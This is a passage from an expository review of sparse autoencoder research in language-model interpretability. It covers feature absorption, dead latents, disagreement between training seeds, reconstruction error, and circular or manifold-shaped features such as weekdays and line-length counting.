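"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" stitches dictionaries together to test whether they are complete. It takes eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserts latents from a larger one into a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information already there and has to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead. Trying every combination would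 have taken too long, so the paper classifies a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7, which predicts the effect on reconstruction fairly well.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". When it is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error is 0.59 higher than usual, and the larger one's is 0.29 higher. Most of the remaining latents were finer versions of latents in the smaller dictionary, but some resembled several of those latents, which suggests that they combine them.

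To test whether latents can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the decoder directions of another autoencoder. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from about four of them. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder of about the same size.

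The stitching results are good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The evidence that latents in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler parts is somewhat weaker. The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and Leask and colleagues didn't test whether the language model uses the parts separately. The model might instead have a single Einstein feature whose direction lies near those for science and German, and the decomposition would then look much the same.

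More generally, dictionaries may not converge on a stable set of latents as they grow. Shi and colleagues describe a test on data with just two true features, two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents, over a wide range of penalties. Dorrell shows that, in the limit, a wide enough dictionary gives every distinct direction in the data its own latent. A falling loss therefore doesn't mean that the dictionary is getting closer to the model's own features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

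### Designs that protect general latents

Several newer designs change the training so that absorption no longer pays. The best known comes from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, and its name refers to Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and require the first m of them to reconstruct the activation on their own, for several values of m at once:

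loss = Σ_m ‖x − (b_d + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m)‖² + the usual sparsity terms.

The example with "short" shows why this helps. We add to the loss the squared error that remains when only the first latent is used to reconstruct the input. When both features occur, this error is 1 with separate latents, because w₂ is missing, and 2 with absorbing latents, because both features are missing. Absorption now raises the expected error by 0.1 and reduces the L1 penalty by only about 0.06λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1.7. In a standard autoencoder, a penalty that large would shrink a latent whose true value is 1 to 0.15.

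Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five nested sizes starting at 2,048. Their baseline was BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so that the number of active latents can vary between tokens. At an L0 of 40, they report the following:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
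| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% longer |

In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general one no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" but kept the general one intact. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders, widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents also made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka.

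Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption substantially, but the evidence for other claimed benefits is weaker. Bussmann and colleagues also reported that Matryoshka latents isolate concepts better, based on two SAEBench tests that a later audit recommended against using. On one of these tests, a dictionary containing only true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The audit did not examine the absorption score.

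Matryoshka training also assumes that broad latents should come first, whether or not the model is organised that way. Shi and colleagues cite an appendix to Korznikov and colleagues' study of synthetic data, in which TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and Matryoshka 0.03% when the features had no hierarchy and were all equally common. Real language models surely have some hierarchy, so this is an extreme case, but it shows how much the assumption can matter. The inner dictionaries are also small, so they should be prone to hedging, by the same arithmetic as the single tilted latent.

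Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) report in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that redundancy also remains. They trained a Matryoshka dictionary seven times. After each round, they kept the smallest set of general latents that accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on the model's predictions, and fixed its encoder directions for the next round. Only 197 of the roughly 65,000 latents were in the set after both of the last two rounds.

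Jin and colleagues tried to reduce absorption without imposing an order. To calculate their penalty for each latent, they take the square root of the sum of its squared values over a batch of tokens, add the same quantity for the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and multiply this sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone 20 times and with feature 2 10 times in a batch of 100 tokens. Before the multiplication, the sum is √30 + √10 ≈ 8.6 for separate latents and √20 + √20 ≈ 8.9 for absorbing ones, whereas L1 is lower for the absorbing ones. The squared cosine is 0 for the separate latents and 0.5 for the absorbing ones, so absorption raises the penalty from 0 to about 4.5.

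The mathematical guarantee holds only if the general feature appears on its own often enough compared with what the specific feature adds. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs in their trained dictionaries met this condition. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, their penalty reduced absorption and splitting without hurting reconstruction, and it added almost nothing to training time because they computed it only every fifth step. Matryoshka dictionaries absorbed even less but were the only ones that made the language model's predictions worse. Bussmann and colleagues had found little such damage, at least at higher L0. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might suppress real features that have similar directions.

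A third approach builds the hierarchy into the rule for when latents fire. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), a latent can have a parent, and its value is zero unless the parent is active. A general latent must therefore be active whenever one of its children is. It could still fire too weakly, but the loss discourages this by training the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the activation without the lower ones, as in Matryoshka training. Children of a rarely active parent may never fire, so training regularly moves children that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to parents with more error left to explain. Cao and colleagues report that the design matches or beats earlier ones on absorption, splitting and reconstruction.

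Cao and colleagues also found that two latents firing together is poor evidence of a real hierarchy. A latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was faintly active whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was, though the concepts are unrelated. The researchers therefore also require both decoder directions to align with a probe for the narrower concept. This makes the tree more coherent, but it doesn't show that the language model computes the narrower concept from the broader one.

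### What happens to circuits

Circuits made of latents inherit all of this. Suppose that in the earlier example the later layers use only feature 1, "starts with S", so that the gradient g of the output measure is w₁. With separate latents, ablating the first lowers the measure by 1 whenever the feature is present, and ablating the second does nothing. With absorbing latents, the first is off when the word is "short". The estimated effect of the second is

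f₂ (d₂ · g) = √2 × (1/√2) = 1.

A circuit for this word would therefore attribute the whole effect to "short" and have no node for "starts with S", although the model uses only the first letter. Averaging over many words doesn't fully solve the problem. Over all the S words in the example, the general latent's mean effect drops from 1 to 0.67, and the circuit gains a node for a feature that the later layers don't use.

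Splitting and composition divide a concept's role among several nodes. Shi and colleagues describe an example from GPT-2 small, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names it has read. Information about which name comes first is spread over at least ten latents. These fire on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious theme, and Shi and colleagues found no study showing that they do different things. A circuit for one prompt might include only one of these latents, and a circuit averaged over many prompts could leave out all of them if each falls below the threshold for inclusion, even though together they matter.

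Transcoders have the same weakness. In one comparison, the number of latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary, while the number of components from a method that decomposes the weights stayed about the same. Grouping related latents might restore some of the lost concepts. Until then, a circuit can be missing nodes without any sign of it. Chanin and colleagues found the gaps in their S latent by comparing it with a probe. When researchers discover a concept only through the dictionary, they have no such reference at first, so a gap is much easier to miss.

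## Why do some latents never fire, and do repeated trainings agree on the rest?

Some latents never fire on any input, or fire so rarely that they contribute nothing, and researchers call them dead. The encoder computes a score for each latent, and the rule φ sets the latent's value to zero if the score is below a cutoff. While the value is zero, the latent adds nothing to x̂, so a small change to its weights doesn't affect the loss and its gradient is zero. Training therefore can't improve a latent whose score stays below the cutoff on every input. It can start firing only if something else changes, such as a shared bias or the scores of competing latents.

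The problem of dead latents was most visible in the large dictionaries of 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of them, respectively, never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so the largest dictionary had only about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without preventive measures, but only 7% were dead in their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

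Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards activations the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues later added an auxiliary loss instead, and counted a latent as dead once it had not fired for about 10 million tokens. They used the 512 dead latents with the highest scores to compute ê, a reconstruction of the remaining error e = x − x̂, and added ‖e − ê‖²/32 to the training loss. This gives those latents a gradient again and increases training compute by about 10%.

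### Why death rates differ between models

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with the same configuration on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, a protein structure predictor. Most of the dead latents were already dead before training began.

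In some models, a few coordinates of the activation have large and nearly constant values on every input. Let μ be the average activation and w_i the encoder weights of latent i. At the start of training the biases are zero, so the latent's score is

w_i · x = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ).

Part of each latent's pre-activation is the same for every input. Suppose one coordinate is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate starts at −10, and the other coordinates vary too little to bring it above zero. With a weight of +0.01, it starts at +10 and fires on every input. Random starting weights make both signs equally likely, so ReLU alone can leave up to half of the latents dead. TopK can leave nearly all of them dead, because the same few latents have the largest values on every input.

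Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. From this they derive the share of latents that should be dead at the start:

share dead ≈ Φ(t − C/γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. For ReLU, t is 0, and for TopK with k of n latents active, t is the value at which Φ(t) = 1 − k/n. With 64 of 8,192 latents active, t is about 2.42. For γ = 15, roughly AlphaFold3's value, the formula then gives 98% of latents dead at the start, and Simon and colleagues measured the same share. Across 454 model-layer combinations, the rank correlation between γ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.89 for TopK and 0.82 for ReLU.

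Training revives only some dead latents. Those that are merely outranked in the TopK selection recover fairly soon, because the scores of the selected latents shrink. Latents whose scores are always negative recover only after the autoencoder's bias has learned μ. The auxiliary loss gives them no gradient, because it also applies ReLU to their scores. In tests on artificial data with γ at 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

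The remedy is to set the bias to the centre of the activations from the start. This cut the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In ESM3, another protein model, a centred dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73. In the genome model Evo1, where four directions hold 99% of the variance, 58% of latents were still dead after training with centring. Rescaling the activations so that all directions had equal variance solved this problem.

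This explanation matters less for language models. Simon and colleagues managed to train a dictionary without dead latents on every language model they tried. Gao and colleagues had already centred their activations, so the dead latents they saw probably had other causes. A high learning rate or sparsity penalty, for example, can also produce dead latents during training.

Dead latents waste compute and make a dictionary's size misleading. If 70% of 32,000 latents are dead, the remaining 9,600 have to cover everything in the activations and may have to mix concepts. But a high death rate doesn't show that the model has few features. On the same activations from AlphaFold3 and ESM3, changing the autoencoder's starting bias made most of the latents fire.

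Some latents instead fire on a large share of tokens, which seems to defeat the purpose of a sparse dictionary. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense latents are an accident of training. From the activations of a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the directions spanned by latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Very few dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before.

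Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because a latent's value can't be negative and so one latent can represent only one direction along a line. Some dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph. One pair closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token, and ablating that direction changed the uncertainty. Dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the model, unlike dead latents, which mostly result from how the autoencoder was trained.

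### Agreement between training runs

One way to check the latents that do fire is to train the autoencoder again and see whether the same ones appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, they paired latents one-to-one across the two dictionaries to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

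Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents in an MLP layer of the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. When nine were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one appeared in none of the other eight. Barez and colleagues also report that fewer than half of the latents often survive a change of seed, though broader groups of related latents may be more consistent.

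Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but many of the others were also easy to interpret. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it fires. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find, and attribution graphs can also change with the seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a list of the features the model uses.

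A sound decomposition might exist even if current training methods find it unreliably, so it matters how much agreement between runs depends on the method. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 16,384 latents. For each latent, they estimated how often a latent with a similar decoder direction appears in other runs.

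| Method | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder directions didn't have to match. But all three methods used the same activations, so much of the disagreement must come from the method. The most stable method also reconstructs the activations worst.

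### Different directions in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues mostly analyse 96 TopK dictionaries. Unstable latents, which recur in at most 5% of runs, fired less than half as often as stable ones. Switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents' descriptions were also more superficial, with the word "substring" appearing in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

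Unstable latents were not random, however. Suppose a model uses every direction within some plane. One dictionary might cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the latents match. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general position and 20 that share a plane. Their autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, while latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

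Similarly, in GPT-2, the main directions that summarise the unstable latents from one SAE training run summarised those from other runs almost as well. This suggests that the model determines the region these latents occupy, while their particular directions within it depend on the run.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than the example of the plane might suggest, because the region is large. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the residual stream's, compared with 80% for the stable latents, so we learn little about what the model stores there from knowing the region. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that some unstable latents may have a different origin. They pooled latents from many runs, kept the ones that recurred most often, and trained briefly with those as the starting point. The resulting dictionary was more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well as before.

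### More data and the same dictionary

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead of the seed. They compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the largest run. The share of latents that matched under Paulo and Belrose's rule was 2%, 17% and 29% for BatchTopK at the three smaller sizes, and 28%, 41% and 47% for ReLU. More data brings the dictionaries closer together, but they reconstruct well long before their latents agree. The runs also seem to have shared their starting weights, since two of the three matched pairs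 listed in the paper have the same position in both dictionaries. Agreement between different seeds could well be lower.

Two autoencoders with identical dictionaries could still describe the same activation differently. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, the activation (3, 4) is both 5d₃ and 3d₁ + 4d₂. If two latents may be active, one encoder can use the first description and another the second, both with no reconstruction error. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries there is always a second encoder that gives different descriptions without adding error. They also prove that the description is nearly unique if the directions that occur together in the data are close enough to perpendicular. Their modified autoencoder, whose changes include allowing negative latent values, was more reproducible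 and had a lower error than a standard TopK autoencoder. Comparing only decoder directions can therefore overstate how similarly two runs describe a particular text.

Paraphrasing a text can also change which latents fire. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether latents that fire on 0.5–5% of activations stayed active. When they raised k from 32 to 128, the probability that a latent stayed active fell from 0.65 to 0.50, even though reconstruction improved. Many of these latents are only barely selected, so a small change in the activation is enough to deactivate them.

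### Tests where the features are known

Agreement between runs doesn't show whether the latents are right, because nobody knows a language model's true features. With synthetic data, researchers choose the features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, each a direction in activation space. Some features tend to occur together, and most belong to a hierarchy in which a specific feature can occur only when its general one does.

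Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents and tested each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.97. The activations therefore contained the information, but the autoencoders failed to separate it cleanly. Another design, Matching Pursuit, selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before selecting the next. It had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When the features were packed more tightly, its reconstruction improved further and its latents got worse, because it exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

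Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the autoencoders and their training, not the hypothesis that features are directions, because they built their data so that the hypothesis is true. This weakens one common excuse for poor results on language models, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis holds for those models. They acknowledge that real features may have a geometry that their data lacks.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately gave their dictionary only a quarter as many latents as there are features, because dictionaries for real models are probably too narrow as well. This width may make hedging inevitable, but they regard recovering features under these conditions as the goal.

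Korznikov and colleagues removed the mismatch in their synthetic test by giving their autoencoders exactly as many latents as there were features, 3,200, and the correct L0 of 20. When some features were much more common than others, the best of the four designs, TopK, recovered only 43% of the features, mostly the common ones. But their data is unusually crowded, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. By a rough calculation, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. The size of the failure may therefore not carry over to language models, but a bias towards common features seems likely to, because they contribute most to the loss.

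### Random models and random dictionaries

Another test with a known answer uses an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They then used a language model to describe a sample of latents and predict from the descriptions where those latents fire. In many settings, the predictions scored similarly for trained and random models. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

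Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in small models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Their explanation is that text is sparse, since each word appears only occasionally, and that a random network preserves much of this structure. The autoencoder may describe the random network correctly, because the network does pass on information about which token it has read, but a high score can't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned.

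Latents in random models mostly fired on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in trained models fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. This is what one would expect if the trained models had built up more abstract concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values throughout training, and in a second they froze the encoder directions. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen version scored nearly as high as a normal autoencoder on interpretability (0.88 against 0.90) and matched it at changing one fact about an entity without changing others.

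The soft-frozen dictionary is much less random than it sounds. A direction can combine 0.8 of its starting vector w with 0.6 of a perpendicular feature direction v, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions almost never come near that in a space of 2,304 dimensions, like this model's residual stream, so the dictionary can learn a great deal within the limit. With the decoder fully frozen, explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 and the score for editing facts fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6, which suggests that training the directions does matter.

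In one test, even the fully frozen decoder matched the trained one. Picking the single best latent to detect a concept gave an accuracy of 0.70 with both. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and suggest that new designs should have to beat these baselines clearly.

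Latents that recur across seeds are better evidence of learned structure than latents that are merely interpretable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the descriptions of latents could still score well, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply. On the trained GPT-2, that share remained large. Stable latents can still repeat the same error, because absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed. A latent for words that start with S, for example, could miss "short" in every run.

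## What do models represent that single directions miss?

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces an activation exactly. To find out how much the reconstruction error e = x − x̂ matters, researchers run the language model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They often compare this damage with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros. If L is the model's loss in each case, the score is

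share of loss recovered = (L_zero − L_x̂) / (L_zero − L_x).

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on loss recovered. The baseline for that score is the model's loss with its residual stream set to zero, which is so high that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They therefore preferred to estimate the compute needed to train a model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstruction, which was about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

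Both figures can be true. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 13 with zeros in its place. The reconstruction then recovers 10.8 of the 11 points lost with zeros, or 98.2%. But because language models improve slowly with compute, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 could easily take ten times as much. The compute comparison is more informative, and it shows that replacing a single layer did a lot of damage.

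Larger dictionaries reduce reconstruction error, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues modelled how the error falls as dictionaries grow, and their formula fitted much better when it included a constant term for error that remains however many latents are added. For GPT-4, the formula implies that about 20% of the variance stays unexplained with 32 active latents, and about 18% with 128. The formula must fail at some size, since an infinitely wide dictionary could give every activation its own latent.

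### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error a simple rule could predict. They fitted a linear map B from the activation to the error on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, for autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. This splits the error into two parts:

e = Bx + n

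The linear part Bx typically accounted for about half of the variance in the error, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The fact that autoencoders tend to undershoot doesn't fully explain this, because undershooting alone would make Bx point in the same direction as x, and their cosine similarity was only about 0.5. The size of the error was even more predictable, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95 for most autoencoders. Most of the tokens that a small dictionary reconstructed badly were also reconstructed badly by larger ones.

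As dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, the linear part of the error shrank. The nonlinear part, n, stayed about the same size in the middle layers and fell somewhat in other layers. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear part contains directions that larger dictionaries learn, and that n mostly doesn't. They also trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on n left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. A slower and more accurate way of choosing the latents' values reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed n.

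These differences are modest, and nobody has shown what n consists of. But both parts of the error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so circuits built from latents have to include the error as extra nodes.

A low error wouldn't settle the matter either. An autoencoder can reconstruct something well and still describe it in pieces that hide its shape.

### Days of the week on a circle

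Most work on sparse autoencoders assumes that a feature has one direction and varies only in strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need more dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can't split it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A feature for location, for example, could split into latitude and longitude if the two vary independently. A circle doesn't split in either way, because each coordinate restricts the other and both are usually nonzero.

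Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Latents can't be negative, so a dictionary that uses the two axes needs four latents, for right, up, left and down. Tuesday then activates two of them, with a total L1 of 1.41. Another dictionary has seven latents, each pointing at one day. Tuesday activates only its own latent, with an L1 of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct all seven days perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the one with seven latents.

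Each of the seven latents has an obvious label, but the order of the days is in the angles between their decoder directions, not in the labels. The cosine similarity between two directions is 0.62 for neighbouring days, such as Monday and Tuesday, and −0.90 for days three apart.

If the feature can take any value around the circle, adding latents keeps lowering the average L1. With n evenly spaced latents and an encoder that describes each point using the two nearest latents, this average is tan(π/n) / (π/n).

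| Latents on the circle | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average L1 | 1.273 | 1.055 | 1.013 | 1.003 |

Each doubling of the number of latents lowers the loss, but by less than the one before. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same pattern in autoencoders trained on points from a circle. They slightly lowered their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each of which fired less often. A large dictionary might therefore use latents to cover ever shorter arcs instead of representing features it still lacks.

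Latents that cover the same curve tend to have similar directions, so Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for such curves by grouping decoder directions according to cosine similarity. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and plotted the result. In GPT-2, three of about 1,000 groups showed days, months and years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. They couldn't tell whether such features were rare or their method had missed others.

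To test whether models use the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the day's token, they changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The models therefore use the circle to identify the day, but this doesn't show that they add days by moving around it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work reporting that Llama does such sums by base-10 addition.

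Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between the days have meaning. In an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre. Weekdays look more like seven separate states than points on a continuous ring. If so, seven latents describe the states quite well and leave out only how they are arranged. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, so quantities that vary continuously may behave differently.

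Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call curved structures of this kind "manifolds". They argue that, ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span the whole curve and fire together at every point. Latents can instead tile the curve, each covering a short stretch. The researchers mostly found an untidy mixture of the two, with some stretches covered several times.

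In their view, this explains many of the poor results with autoencoders. Autoencoders trained with different seeds can tile the same curve differently, and steering with one latent pushes the activation off the curve. The point about seeds is convincing, and it matches the example of latents that share a plane. But the account explains the probing results less well. Kantamneni and colleagues let their probes combine up to 128 latents, enough to read a whole group at once, and still saw no meaningful gain over ordinary probes.

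### Counting characters along a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To predict where a line breaks, a language model has to determine how many characters the line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, without their character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

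A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. In one crosscoder with 10 million latents, ten latents track the number of characters so far. One fires at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65, and the ranges widen as the count increases. For most counts, two latents are active.

The overlapping ranges suggested that the model represents the count along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a twisting path, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. When they replaced this part of the activation with the average for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place. A linear probe can predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone who used only a probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

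The extra dimensions let the model tell many counts apart without needing very long vectors. They also make it possible to compare the count with the line width. In a simplified version with two dimensions, a count c sits at angle ωc on a circle and a line width w at angle ωw, where ω is small enough that the values don't wrap around. An attention head can rotate the count by a further angle ωr before taking the dot product, which gives

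cos(ω(w − c − r)).

The dot product is largest when exactly r characters remain, whatever the line width w. If w and the character count c both lay along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to w × c, which grows with both and has no peak near the end of the line.

One of Claude's attention heads similarly lines up the real curves, matching each count with a slightly larger line width, so that the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates these cases. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

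This account also correctly predicted that inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary text would disrupt the model's line breaking. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, so the inserted characters drew their attention away from the line break. Most other pairs of characters had a much weaker effect.

A description in terms of latents splits the rotation into many separate interactions, such as the one between a latent for "the previous line had 40–60 characters" and a latent for "35–50 characters so far". Each interaction is real, but the list doesn't show that they are all part of one operation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of understanding such a description a "complexity tax". Reading the texts on which the latents fired didn't help much, because dozens of latents seemed to be vaguely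 about line breaks. Their roles became clear only on artificial text with known counts. *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, also reports that automatic labels often miss what such latents do in counting.

The latents were still essential to the discovery. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes and patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, rather than subdividing it endlessly as they did the toy circle, although a few latents split by line width.

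It is less clear how far the approach extends. Researchers could trace the curve because they can compute the character count for any text. Most concepts cannot be computed with a formula, and Gurnee and colleagues relied on latents alone for the parts of the task that involve word meaning.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In both examples, researchers had to look beyond the dictionary to learn how the model uses its activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that this problem is general. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe the activations concisely, from features of the model, which give the simplest description of the model's whole computation.

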